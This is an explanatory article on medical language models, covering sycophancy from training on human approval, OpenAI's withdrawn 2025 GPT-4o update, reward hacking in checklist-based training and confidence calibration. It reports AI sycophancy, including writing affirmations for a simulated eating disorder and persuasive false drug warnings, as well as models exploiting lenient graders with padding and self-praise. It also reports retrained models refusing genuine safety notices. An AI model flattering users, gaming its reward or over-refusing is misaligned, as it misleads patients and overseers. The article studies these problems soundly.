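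The repaired run doesn't prove that the problem goes away. It measured accuracy and the reward model's score, but a model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing in the 28% of cases it gets wrong. Only another human study could settle that. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and they accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products.

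For medical systems, the practical issue is how much the grader can verify. A pharmacist with the drug's official label can reward the correct dose even if the reply is clumsily worded. A member of the public choosing between two replies about a rash is more like the reward model that was not given the story. A checklist written by clinicians can supply some of the missing knowledge, but only for the items it covers.

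### Do raters prefer assertive answers?

The mechanism depends on people approving confident answers too readily, and several studies suggest that they do. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), cited by Wen and colleagues, found that assertive wording made raters less likely to notice factual errors. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined the kind of preference data developers use in post-training and found that people were biased against text expressing uncertainty.

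Reward models can learn the same preference for confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that they favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of quality. This matters in medicine because raters who dislike hedging can penalise necessary warnings along with empty disclaimers. If they mark down "this depends on your kidney function" as often as "I am only an AI", training will discourage both.

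Post-training can also damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after this stage on multiple-choice exam questions. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards the match was clearly worse. The result covers one model and measures these probabilities rather than the confidence the model stated to users. It also doesn't isolate the effect of training on human approval from that of the other parts of post-training.

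Later work suggests the damage is at least partly avoidable. Leng and colleagues changed how the reward treated stated confidence, which reduced calibration error while the models' general performance stayed similar. A developer who uses RLHF can therefore make a model less overconfident, but has to reward something besides approval to do so.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made the same mistake seen in laboratory experiments, despite using many rewards and many tests. The company trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

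OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

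OpenAI's checks before launch were vulnerable to the same bias as the training because they also relied partly on users' approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions.

The release began on 24 April 2025. By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also said in the statement, as quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

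OpenAI already had a written rule against this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section on avoiding sycophancy. The update still rewarded answers that broke this rule. A medical AI provider's published principles are similarly weak evidence of how its product behaves unless the provider also tests whether the product follows them.

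The episode supports a narrower conclusion than Wen and colleagues meant their experiment to establish. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. The company did not report how the model behaved with only the thumbs-up reward removed. The approval also came from ordinary users reacting to replies about their own lives, rather than from paid raters following instructions. Users may be especially inclined to reward agreement because they have a stake in the answer.

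OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about hallucination, deception or personality block a release even when user ratings look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would list known limitations when announcing changes. Its account contains no measurements of how well these fixes worked.

### Agreement with false medical claims

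A sycophantic model reinforces a false belief the reader already has, rather than persuading them of a new one. In medicine, the existing belief may be a self-diagnosis, a fear or a mistaken idea about a drug. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four tasks and thought it probably came from how developers train such models.

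The same paper gives the example of a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A model may respond with soothing language and a balanced list of unlikely scenarios, which treats the fear as reasonable. A therapist would try to arrange experiences that contradict the fear. The paper makes a clinical argument and does not measure how often chatbots respond this way or what happens to patients afterwards.

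Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models would write medical falsehoods they had the knowledge to recognise. They chose 50 drugs, from very common to rare, each with one brand name and one generic name. Earlier work had shown that the models could match these names almost perfectly. The researchers then asked the models for a persuasive letter warning people that one version had new side effects and advising them to take the other.

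In the main set of tests, called generic-to-brand, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in all 50 cases. Llama3-8B complied in 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but in only 21 cases. Chen and colleagues report similar results when the brand and generic names were swapped. These models date from 2023 and 2024.

The request is a severe test of obedience, but it differs from an ordinary patient's question because the user asks for a letter rather than asking whether the claim is true. A warning about only one of a drug's names is also not always absurd, since a manufacturer can recall one version over a contaminated batch. Chen and colleagues attribute the compliance to training that rewards helpfulness, but they did not compare models before and after such training, so their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence for the behaviour.

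Chen and colleagues also tested simple fixes. Telling the models that they could refuse raised refusals to 31 of 50 for GPT-4o and 32 of 50 for GPT-4, but had little effect on the Llama models. Adding a reminder to recall how the brand and generic names relate worked much better. With both instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and correctly explained why in 47 of 50 cases. Llama3-8B refused outright in 33 cases but didn't give the right reason, which would not clear up a patient's confusion. They point out that the reminder also requires someone to know in advance which fact the model should recall.

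Further training removed that requirement. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples of illogical drug requests paired with good refusals, then tested them on cancer drugs not in the examples. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, with a correct explanation in 79% of cases. Llama3-8B's rose from 30% to 99%, with a correct explanation in 70%. The refusals carried over to requests outside medicine that relied on false distinctions, such as treating a writer and the writer's pseudonym as two people. Scores on general and medical exams hardly changed.

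The retrained models also refused some reasonable requests. Of 20 such requests, half of them based on real drug safety recalls, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama3-8B fulfilled 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few to estimate the refusal rate precisely, but a tool that rejected a quarter or more of genuine safety notices would be hard to use in a hospital pharmacy.

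Newer chatbots can still give way to a user's suggestion. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) compared diagnostic accuracy under neutral prompts, prompts with a misleading cue and prompts with an authoritative cue. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 43.5% with the misleading cue and to 28.5% with the authoritative one. Gemini's fell from 65.0% to 53.0% and 32.5%, respectively. Grok was less affected, but its accuracy still fell from 58.5% to 39.5% with the authoritative cue. A clinician who mentions a suspected diagnosis when asking for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back even if it is wrong.

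Models seem to resist familiar falsehoods more easily. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested eleven vaccine myths on models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Every model rejected every myth, even when the user posed as a convinced believer, and medical experts found no substantial misinformation in the answers. But the answers to believers were harder to read, and the study did not test whether they changed anyone's mind. Public health bodies have rebutted these myths many times, so the models had plenty of text to learn from, which they would not have for a patient's private theory about a symptom.

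### Does a warmer manner make a model less accurate?

Developers of health chatbots have good reasons to want a kind tone, especially for frightened patients. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether such a tone affects the content. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people to sound warmer, aiming to keep the same information. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

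On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. The average increase was 7.43 points across that test and three others, which covered general facts, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for ordinary questions, so 7.43 points is the better guide to the increase when a user simply asks a question.

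The gap widened when the user's message resembled one from a worried patient. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness, 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 12.1 points higher when the message contained both a false belief and an emotion. A developer who tests a chatbot only on neutral exam questions would miss part of this effect.

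Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rate was still 6.99 points higher. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Retraining alone therefore doesn't explain the increase in errors, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

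The models in this experiment learned by imitating warm examples, with no human approval used as a reward. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025 preprint) notes that the trade-off can grow without any training on preferences. One plausible reason is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns the tone from human text also learns the avoidance. On this evidence, removing thumbs-up ratings from training would not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

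Adding a request for warmth to a chatbot's standing instructions had a smaller and less consistent effect than retraining it to be warm. But when users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points for one model and 12 for another. A hospital that adds a line about empathy to a chatbot's instructions should therefore repeat its accuracy tests, including some questions from users who are upset and mistaken.

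## Does training against medical checklists make answers better or only more complete?

Training a model against medical checklists makes its answers more complete. In several 2026 experiments on small open models, it also made them longer, less accurate or slower to reach the urgent advice. A checklist written by clinicians gives the grader knowledge that ordinary raters lack, but the grader gives credit only for what the checklist covers and can give it by mistake.

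### How HealthBench grades an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known medical benchmark of this kind, in 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria. A typical conversation has 11 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese benchmark, notes that language models generated most of the HealthBench conversations.

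Each criterion adds points for content that a good answer includes or subtracts points for a fault. A grading model, GPT-4.1, uses the conversation and the answer to judge whether each criterion applies. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains.

GPT-4.1's verdicts match physicians' about as well as physicians' verdicts match one another, which is a modest standard. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that when several physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. *GAPS* (2025) criticises the criteria themselves because the physicians gave no explicit evidence for them or reason for their weights. *GAPS* promotes a rival benchmark built from clinical guidelines,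 but its criticism still matters for training because the weights determine what the model learns to prioritise.

Responding under uncertainty is one of HealthBench's seven themes, and physicians sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contain. In some, the uncertainty is reducible because the user phrased the question ambiguously or left out context, as when a parent doesn't mention a feverish baby's age. In others, medicine has no settled answer.

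Borgohain and Mariathas report that the odds of physicians disagreeing on a grade were about 2.5 times higher when the uncertainty was reducible, meaning that more information could resolve it. Genuine medical ambiguity had no effect. Physicians disagreed least on criteria about hedging (19.2%) and most on criteria about seeking context (30.0%). HealthBench is therefore less reliable for judging whether a model should have asked another question than for judging whether it hedged properly.

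### From checklist to training reward

Developers can use the same kind of checklist as a reward, with a grading model checking each answer against the criteria. The usual reward is a weighted sum:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here m is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion applies and 0 if not. Faults have negative weights, and a total below zero counts as zero. If all the weights are positive, the reward is the weighted share of the checklist that the answer covers.

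Checklists let developers train models on open-ended questions that have no single correct answer. The method also scales, because language models can write the checklists. The experiments described here mostly used RubricHub, a public collection of model-written checklists, and kept HealthBench for testing.

### When the grader gives credit too easily

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the grader matters. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained copies of Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical questions, varying only the grader. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1%.

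Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the grader had begun to credit since the last check and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. By the end of training, most of the new credit from the weak grader was for things that the panel judged missing from the answers. These figures cover only new credit, so they don't mean that 65% of the finished model's score was undeserved.

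HealthBench scores diverged in the same way. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the grader kept giving it higher rewards. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end, with a score of 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 of the grading errors and sorted them into three kinds:

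- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts, and the answer meets only some of them. An answer might advise seeing a doctor but not say how soon.
- **Credit for something unstated (34.6%).** The grader infers a claim or reason that the answer never gives.
- **Credit for the right topic (29.4%).** The answer mentions fever in infants, for instance, and the grader accepts this in place of the specific temperature that calls for urgent care.

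The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. A better grader therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove its causes.

A grader can also favor particular wording. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such biases by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on HealthBench data. Ordinary training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the grader gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves, the model learned to write such praise and its score fell to 36.1, below where it started. It never learned to exploit a bonus for a particular layout. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit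 a grader's bias toward self-praise, but it doesn't measure how often real graders have that bias.

### Errors that the checklist does not cover

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the model trained with the strong grader to the original model, which had no checklist training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging answers against the checklist, but the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

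On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness. It lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

One likely reason is that a checklist writer can list what an answer should contain but not everything that might be wrong with it. In the training checklists, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% checked that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced checklists, so their evidence for this cause is correlational.

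Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested the blind spot by inserting errors into answers. OpenAI's o3 wrote the originals, and a second model added one error to each, choosing from 13 types that included wrong doses, unjustified confidence and failure to ask for needed information. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or management.

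The checklist scores often didn't change. In one illustration, an answer with a hundredfold dose error scored the same as the safe version. The problem appeared in both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark based on real chats with clinicians. Clinicians wrote the criteria for both. Better source material doesn't solve the problem, because physicians writing a checklist cannot foresee every false statement a model might add.

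Criteria that state specific facts help a checklist tell correct answers from false ones. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues measured how often a detailed checklist scored the correct answer higher, counting ties as half. For the hardest falsehoods, the figure was 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria, it fell to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Checking answers against retrieved sources caught some errors that the checklists missed, but it also flagged some of the original answers.

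### When extra advice makes up for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum itself. Suppose the checklist for the parent of the feverish seven-week-old has five criteria of equal weight. The reply should tell the parent to get medical help now, give the 38 °C threshold for young babies, list danger signs, explain how to take a temperature, and recommend regular feeds. A reply that meets every criterion except the first scores 0.8, even though it omits the instruction the parent most needs.

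If the first three criteria form a group that counts only when all three are met, the same reply scores 0.4, because the group carries three-fifths of the weight and scores zero. Adding the missing instruction would then raise the score by 0.6 instead of 0.2. The drawback is that if the reply also lacked the danger signs, adding the instruction alone would not raise the score, so the model would get no reward for partial progress.

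The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to test how different changes affect the summed reward. On a 100-point scale, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with different versions of the reward and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on 34 criteria that physicians agreed on for use across conversations, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. They did not use these 34 criteria in training.

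| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Criteria grouped and rewritten | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

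The weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. A developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the model had improved. Giving critical criteria more weight did not help.

One test message read "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One required a referral that was not "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". The other required the reply to ask for the information that determines whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation. The model trained on grouped and rewritten criteria met both in 5,277 characters. The researchers chose this case as a clear illustration, so it doesn't show how often the difference arises.

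Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness but left the model well below its starting point. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material increases it. Having the grader read the whole checklist and give one overall score also produced this gain, bringing appropriateness to 36.7.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to combining the criteria in a weighted sum, though its own results support both explanations. Adding one criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised the weighted-sum model's score from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Doing both raised it to 43.1. The gain from the added criterion is less surprising because that criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test.

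The most encouraging result came when the researchers used no reward and instead trained the same model to imitate answers that another team had selected as the best of six by checklist score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model, and coverage was about as high as with the grouped and rewritten criteria. However, the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points. On this evidence, it is safer to use a checklist to choose examples than as a score to maximise.

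### How far to trust these results

AI judges produced nearly all of these measurements. No clinician compared the trained models' answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and no patient used them. The paper's main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians slightly less than the average physician did, scoring 0.62 against 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

The size of the loss in appropriateness depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded a fall of 28.1 points, but a judge from the same family as the training grader recorded only 8.2. It is more certain that answers got worse than by how much. When the researchers hid the checklist and asked for an overall preference, two judges from different companies both favoured the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of the pairs they decided.

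One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the model trained on grouped and rewritten criteria to the untrained model in about two-thirds of decided pairs, but another, GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the untrained model in about four-fifths. It is therefore unclear whether grouping the criteria produces a better medical assistant than no checklist training.

The models were also small. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same rise in undeserved credit with versions of up to 32 billion parameters, so the effect is not limited to the smallest models. But they trained each version only once, and larger commercial models may respond differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested only single replies, so it could not show whether a model would give the urgent advice after a follow-up question.

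### Length penalties and a reward for precision

Because longer answers cover more criteria, some evaluators now penalize length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and the HealthBench Professional paper as examples. A length penalty reduces the benefit of padding, but it doesn't identify which sentences are worth keeping. The models in the table already lost reward for very long answers during training. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and raised appropriateness by only about one point.

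An October 2026 remedy called FORK judges the sentences themselves. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, split each answer into units of about a sentence. They define precision as the share of units that are both factually correct and necessary, and combine it with coverage. In the version that weights the two equally,

reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

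An answer with coverage of 0.8 scores 0.38 if only a quarter of its sentences qualify. If the model cuts padding until three-quarters qualify and coverage stays the same, the answer scores 0.77.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. On HealthBench, GPT-5.4 preferred the model trained on ordinary coverage to the untrained model only 7.1% of the time. For the model trained with FORK the figure was 74.1%, and coverage hardly fell, from 25.9 to 25.2. On a separate medical test set, average length dropped from 9,195 characters to 3,533. (The paper's abstract gives smaller gains because it compares FORK with the best of the other coverage-based rewards, not with the ordinary one.)

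FORK reduces padding and false claims, but it still treats a missed emergency as an ordinary omission. In the five-criteria example, a reply that left out the referral would still earn 0.89 if all its sentences were correct and necessary. FORK also counts a sentence as unnecessary if it matches no criterion on the checklist, so a useful question that the checklist writer didn't think of would lower the reward. A simpler reward, based on an AI grader's overall preference, won nearly as often on HealthBench (71.6%), though with somewhat lower coverage.

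### What remains unknown about commercial models

A HealthBench score is weak evidence of how a company trained its model. When OpenAI launched the benchmark, its o3 model scored 0.60, compared with 0.54 for xAI's Grok 3, 0.52 for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 0.32 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Those models are now old, so their scores are useful mainly as a baseline. Higher scores since then could come from better medical judgement, training on similar checklists, or both.

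Scores are also hard to compare unless they come from the same grader. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, uses GPT-4o-mini as its default grader, the same model that was the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the untrained model's appropriateness at 54.1, while GPT-5.6-luna scored it at 33.7.

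The experiments on open models can't show whether a particular commercial assistant has the same fault. That depends on whether its developer trains on checklists, who writes them, which model grades the answers, whether the reward is a simple sum, and what other rewards the developer uses. OpenAI said in 2025 that it trained ChatGPT on several rewards at once, including one for correct answers, and such a mix could offset the tendency to pad answers. A hospital could ask its supplier for results on physicians' criteria that the developer kept out of training, since criteria of that kind revealed the loss in the open models.

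## Can a medical language model report how sure it is?

Language models give a confidence figure when asked, but the figure is usually a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. On medical exam questions, models from 2023 and 2024 gave nearly the same figure for wrong answers as for right ones. Developers can get better estimates by reading the probabilities a model assigns to its words, or by asking a question several times and checking whether the answers agree. GPT-5's stated confidence closely matched its accuracy on ordinary exam questions, but it seldom declined to answer when researchers removed the right answer from the options.

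### Ways to estimate confidence

The simplest way to find out how sure a model says it is is to ask it. In any chatbot, a user can request a confidence score from 0 to 100 with the answer, or send the answer back to the model and ask how certain it is. Researchers call the result verbalised confidence. The model generates it as text, like the rest of the reply, so training that rewards confident wording can inflate it.

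Another method uses the probabilities a model assigns to tokens as it writes. If an exam question has options A to E, a researcher can look up the probability of the letter the model chose. For a longer answer, the researcher can average the probabilities of all its tokens. The researcher must either run the model on their own computers or use a programming interface that supplies the probabilities, because ordinary chat windows don't show them.

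Paying for a programming interface doesn't guarantee access to token probabilities either. Bentegeac, Hamroun and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not supply them in 2024 (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, 2025). Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026). Bentegeac and colleagues call the method easily accessible, which is fair for a hospital's software team using a supported model but not for a patient with a phone.

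Sampling means asking the same question several times. Models choose their words partly at random, so an uncertain model tends to give varying answers. With multiple-choice questions, a researcher can simply count the letters. Free text is harder, because "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are the same drug, while "take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words. A method called semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

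entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of answers in one group. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0, and if they split five and five, it is 1. Entropy also captures how scattered the minority is. The answers A, A, A, B, B and A, A, A, B, C both have a 60% majority, but the second set has higher entropy.

Anyone can roughly check how sure a chatbot is by asking it the same question in a few new conversations and comparing the answers. Repeating the question ten or twenty times is practical only for software, and the developer pays for each repeat. Disagreement among the answers is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

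### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

Researchers use three main measures to judge these estimates. For calibration error, they sort answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

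The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum for a useful confidence measure.

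Suppose a model gives ten answers, all with 90% confidence, and six are right. The calibration error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33. The AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer has the same stated confidence as every wrong one, so the confidence doesn't help identify the four wrong answers.

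Changing the labels on the same ten answers shows how the measures differ.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the six right, 80% for the four wrong | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

In the last row, the percentages are badly inflated, but someone who knew to distrust any answer rated below 90% would still catch every error. A developer can often correct inflated percentages by comparing them with past results, but this can't separate answers that all have the same label.

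### Stated confidence on exam questions

Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam in May and June 2024. Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, to 89% for GPT-4o. Every model consistently rated its confidence above 80 out of 100, whether it was right or wrong, and GPT-3.5's median was 100. The AUROC of stated confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, though the range in the paper's detailed table is 0.51 to 0.70.

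GPT-4o's calibration error was below 10%, and its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10. A program that was equally accurate but attached "89%" to every answer would have a calibration error of zero and about the same Brier score. Constant high confidence looks well calibrated when a model is usually right, so a supplier that quotes only a calibration figure has not shown that its tool can flag its own mistakes.

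Token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs from about 0.70 to 0.87. At the best cut-off for GPT-4o's token probabilities, 98% of the answers above it were right, compared with 66% of those below. At the best cut-off for stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. Bentegeac and colleagues chose and tested the cut-offs on the same questions, so the differences in accuracy would probably be smaller on new questions.

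Token probabilities are also easy to misread. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounded to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 97% would fall in the doubtful group. The method was less reliable for small models in Chinese. On questions from mainland China's exam, the AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smaller Llama 3.1.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar and colleagues (2025) had 12 models express their confidence by dividing 100% among the four options of each question. The 1,965 questions consisted of 655 originals from five specialties and two rewordings of each. Average confidence across the models was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The abstract gives GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 percentage points as the largest, but the paper's table implies a gap of 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. Qwen2-7B's average confidence was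 slightly higher for wrong answers.

Weaker models also tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with confidence of about 76%, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with confidence of about 63%. GPT-4o was underconfident on average in this test, although its stated confidence was above 80 in the test by Bentegeac and colleagues. The two tests used different questions and asked for confidence in different ways. In this one, the model had to divide 100% among several options, which may have lowered the figure. A hospital that compares two tools by their stated confidence should at least ask both for it in the same way.

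The broadest survey, *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi et al., 2025 preprint), covered 48 models and 300 questions in the style of the gastroenterology board exam. Even the best-calibrated models, including o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were substantially overconfident, with Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.2 and AUROCs of about 0.6. The highest AUROC was 0.626, for o1-mini. These models were all current in 2024, so the results don't describe today's leading products.

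### When repeated answers work better

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the main methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on ten open models and 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers per question, gave the best results overall. Its AUROCs were 0.84 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.86 for s1.1-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering, compared with 0.66 and 0.74 for average token probability. Testoni and Calixto note that Savage and colleagues had already found that sampling worked best for diagnosis and treatment questions on older models, although its calibration was still inadequate.

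The most accurate model was not always the best at signalling doubt. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model tested, had the best AUROC in obstetrics and gynaecology, although it answered only about 51% of the questions correctly and its confidence percentages were badly calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (about 89% against 85%) but less well calibrated.

Results also varied by type of question. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, was the most accurate on questions about procedures and operations, but its confidence was the least reliable there. A confidence display tested on definitions, which were easy for nearly all the models, could therefore fail for a surgeon asking about an operation.

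Testoni and Calixto also tried a signal that needs less computation for the two reasoning models. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the written reasoning. A simple formula fitted to these counts had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.77 from a single answer, and a lower calibration error than semantic entropy. The method needs visible reasoning and a set of questions with known answers to fit the formula, so an ordinary user could not apply it.

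Another approach, conformal prediction, replaces the percentage with a short list of answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90%. DeepSeek-R1-70B's lists contained the right answer 93.8% of the time and averaged 1.18 options, but Llama-3.1-70B's contained it only 85.5% of the time. A list suits diagnosis because it keeps alternatives in view. But the 90% target is an average over many questions, so the lists can miss the right answer more often for a particular specialty or group of patients.

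### What newer models add

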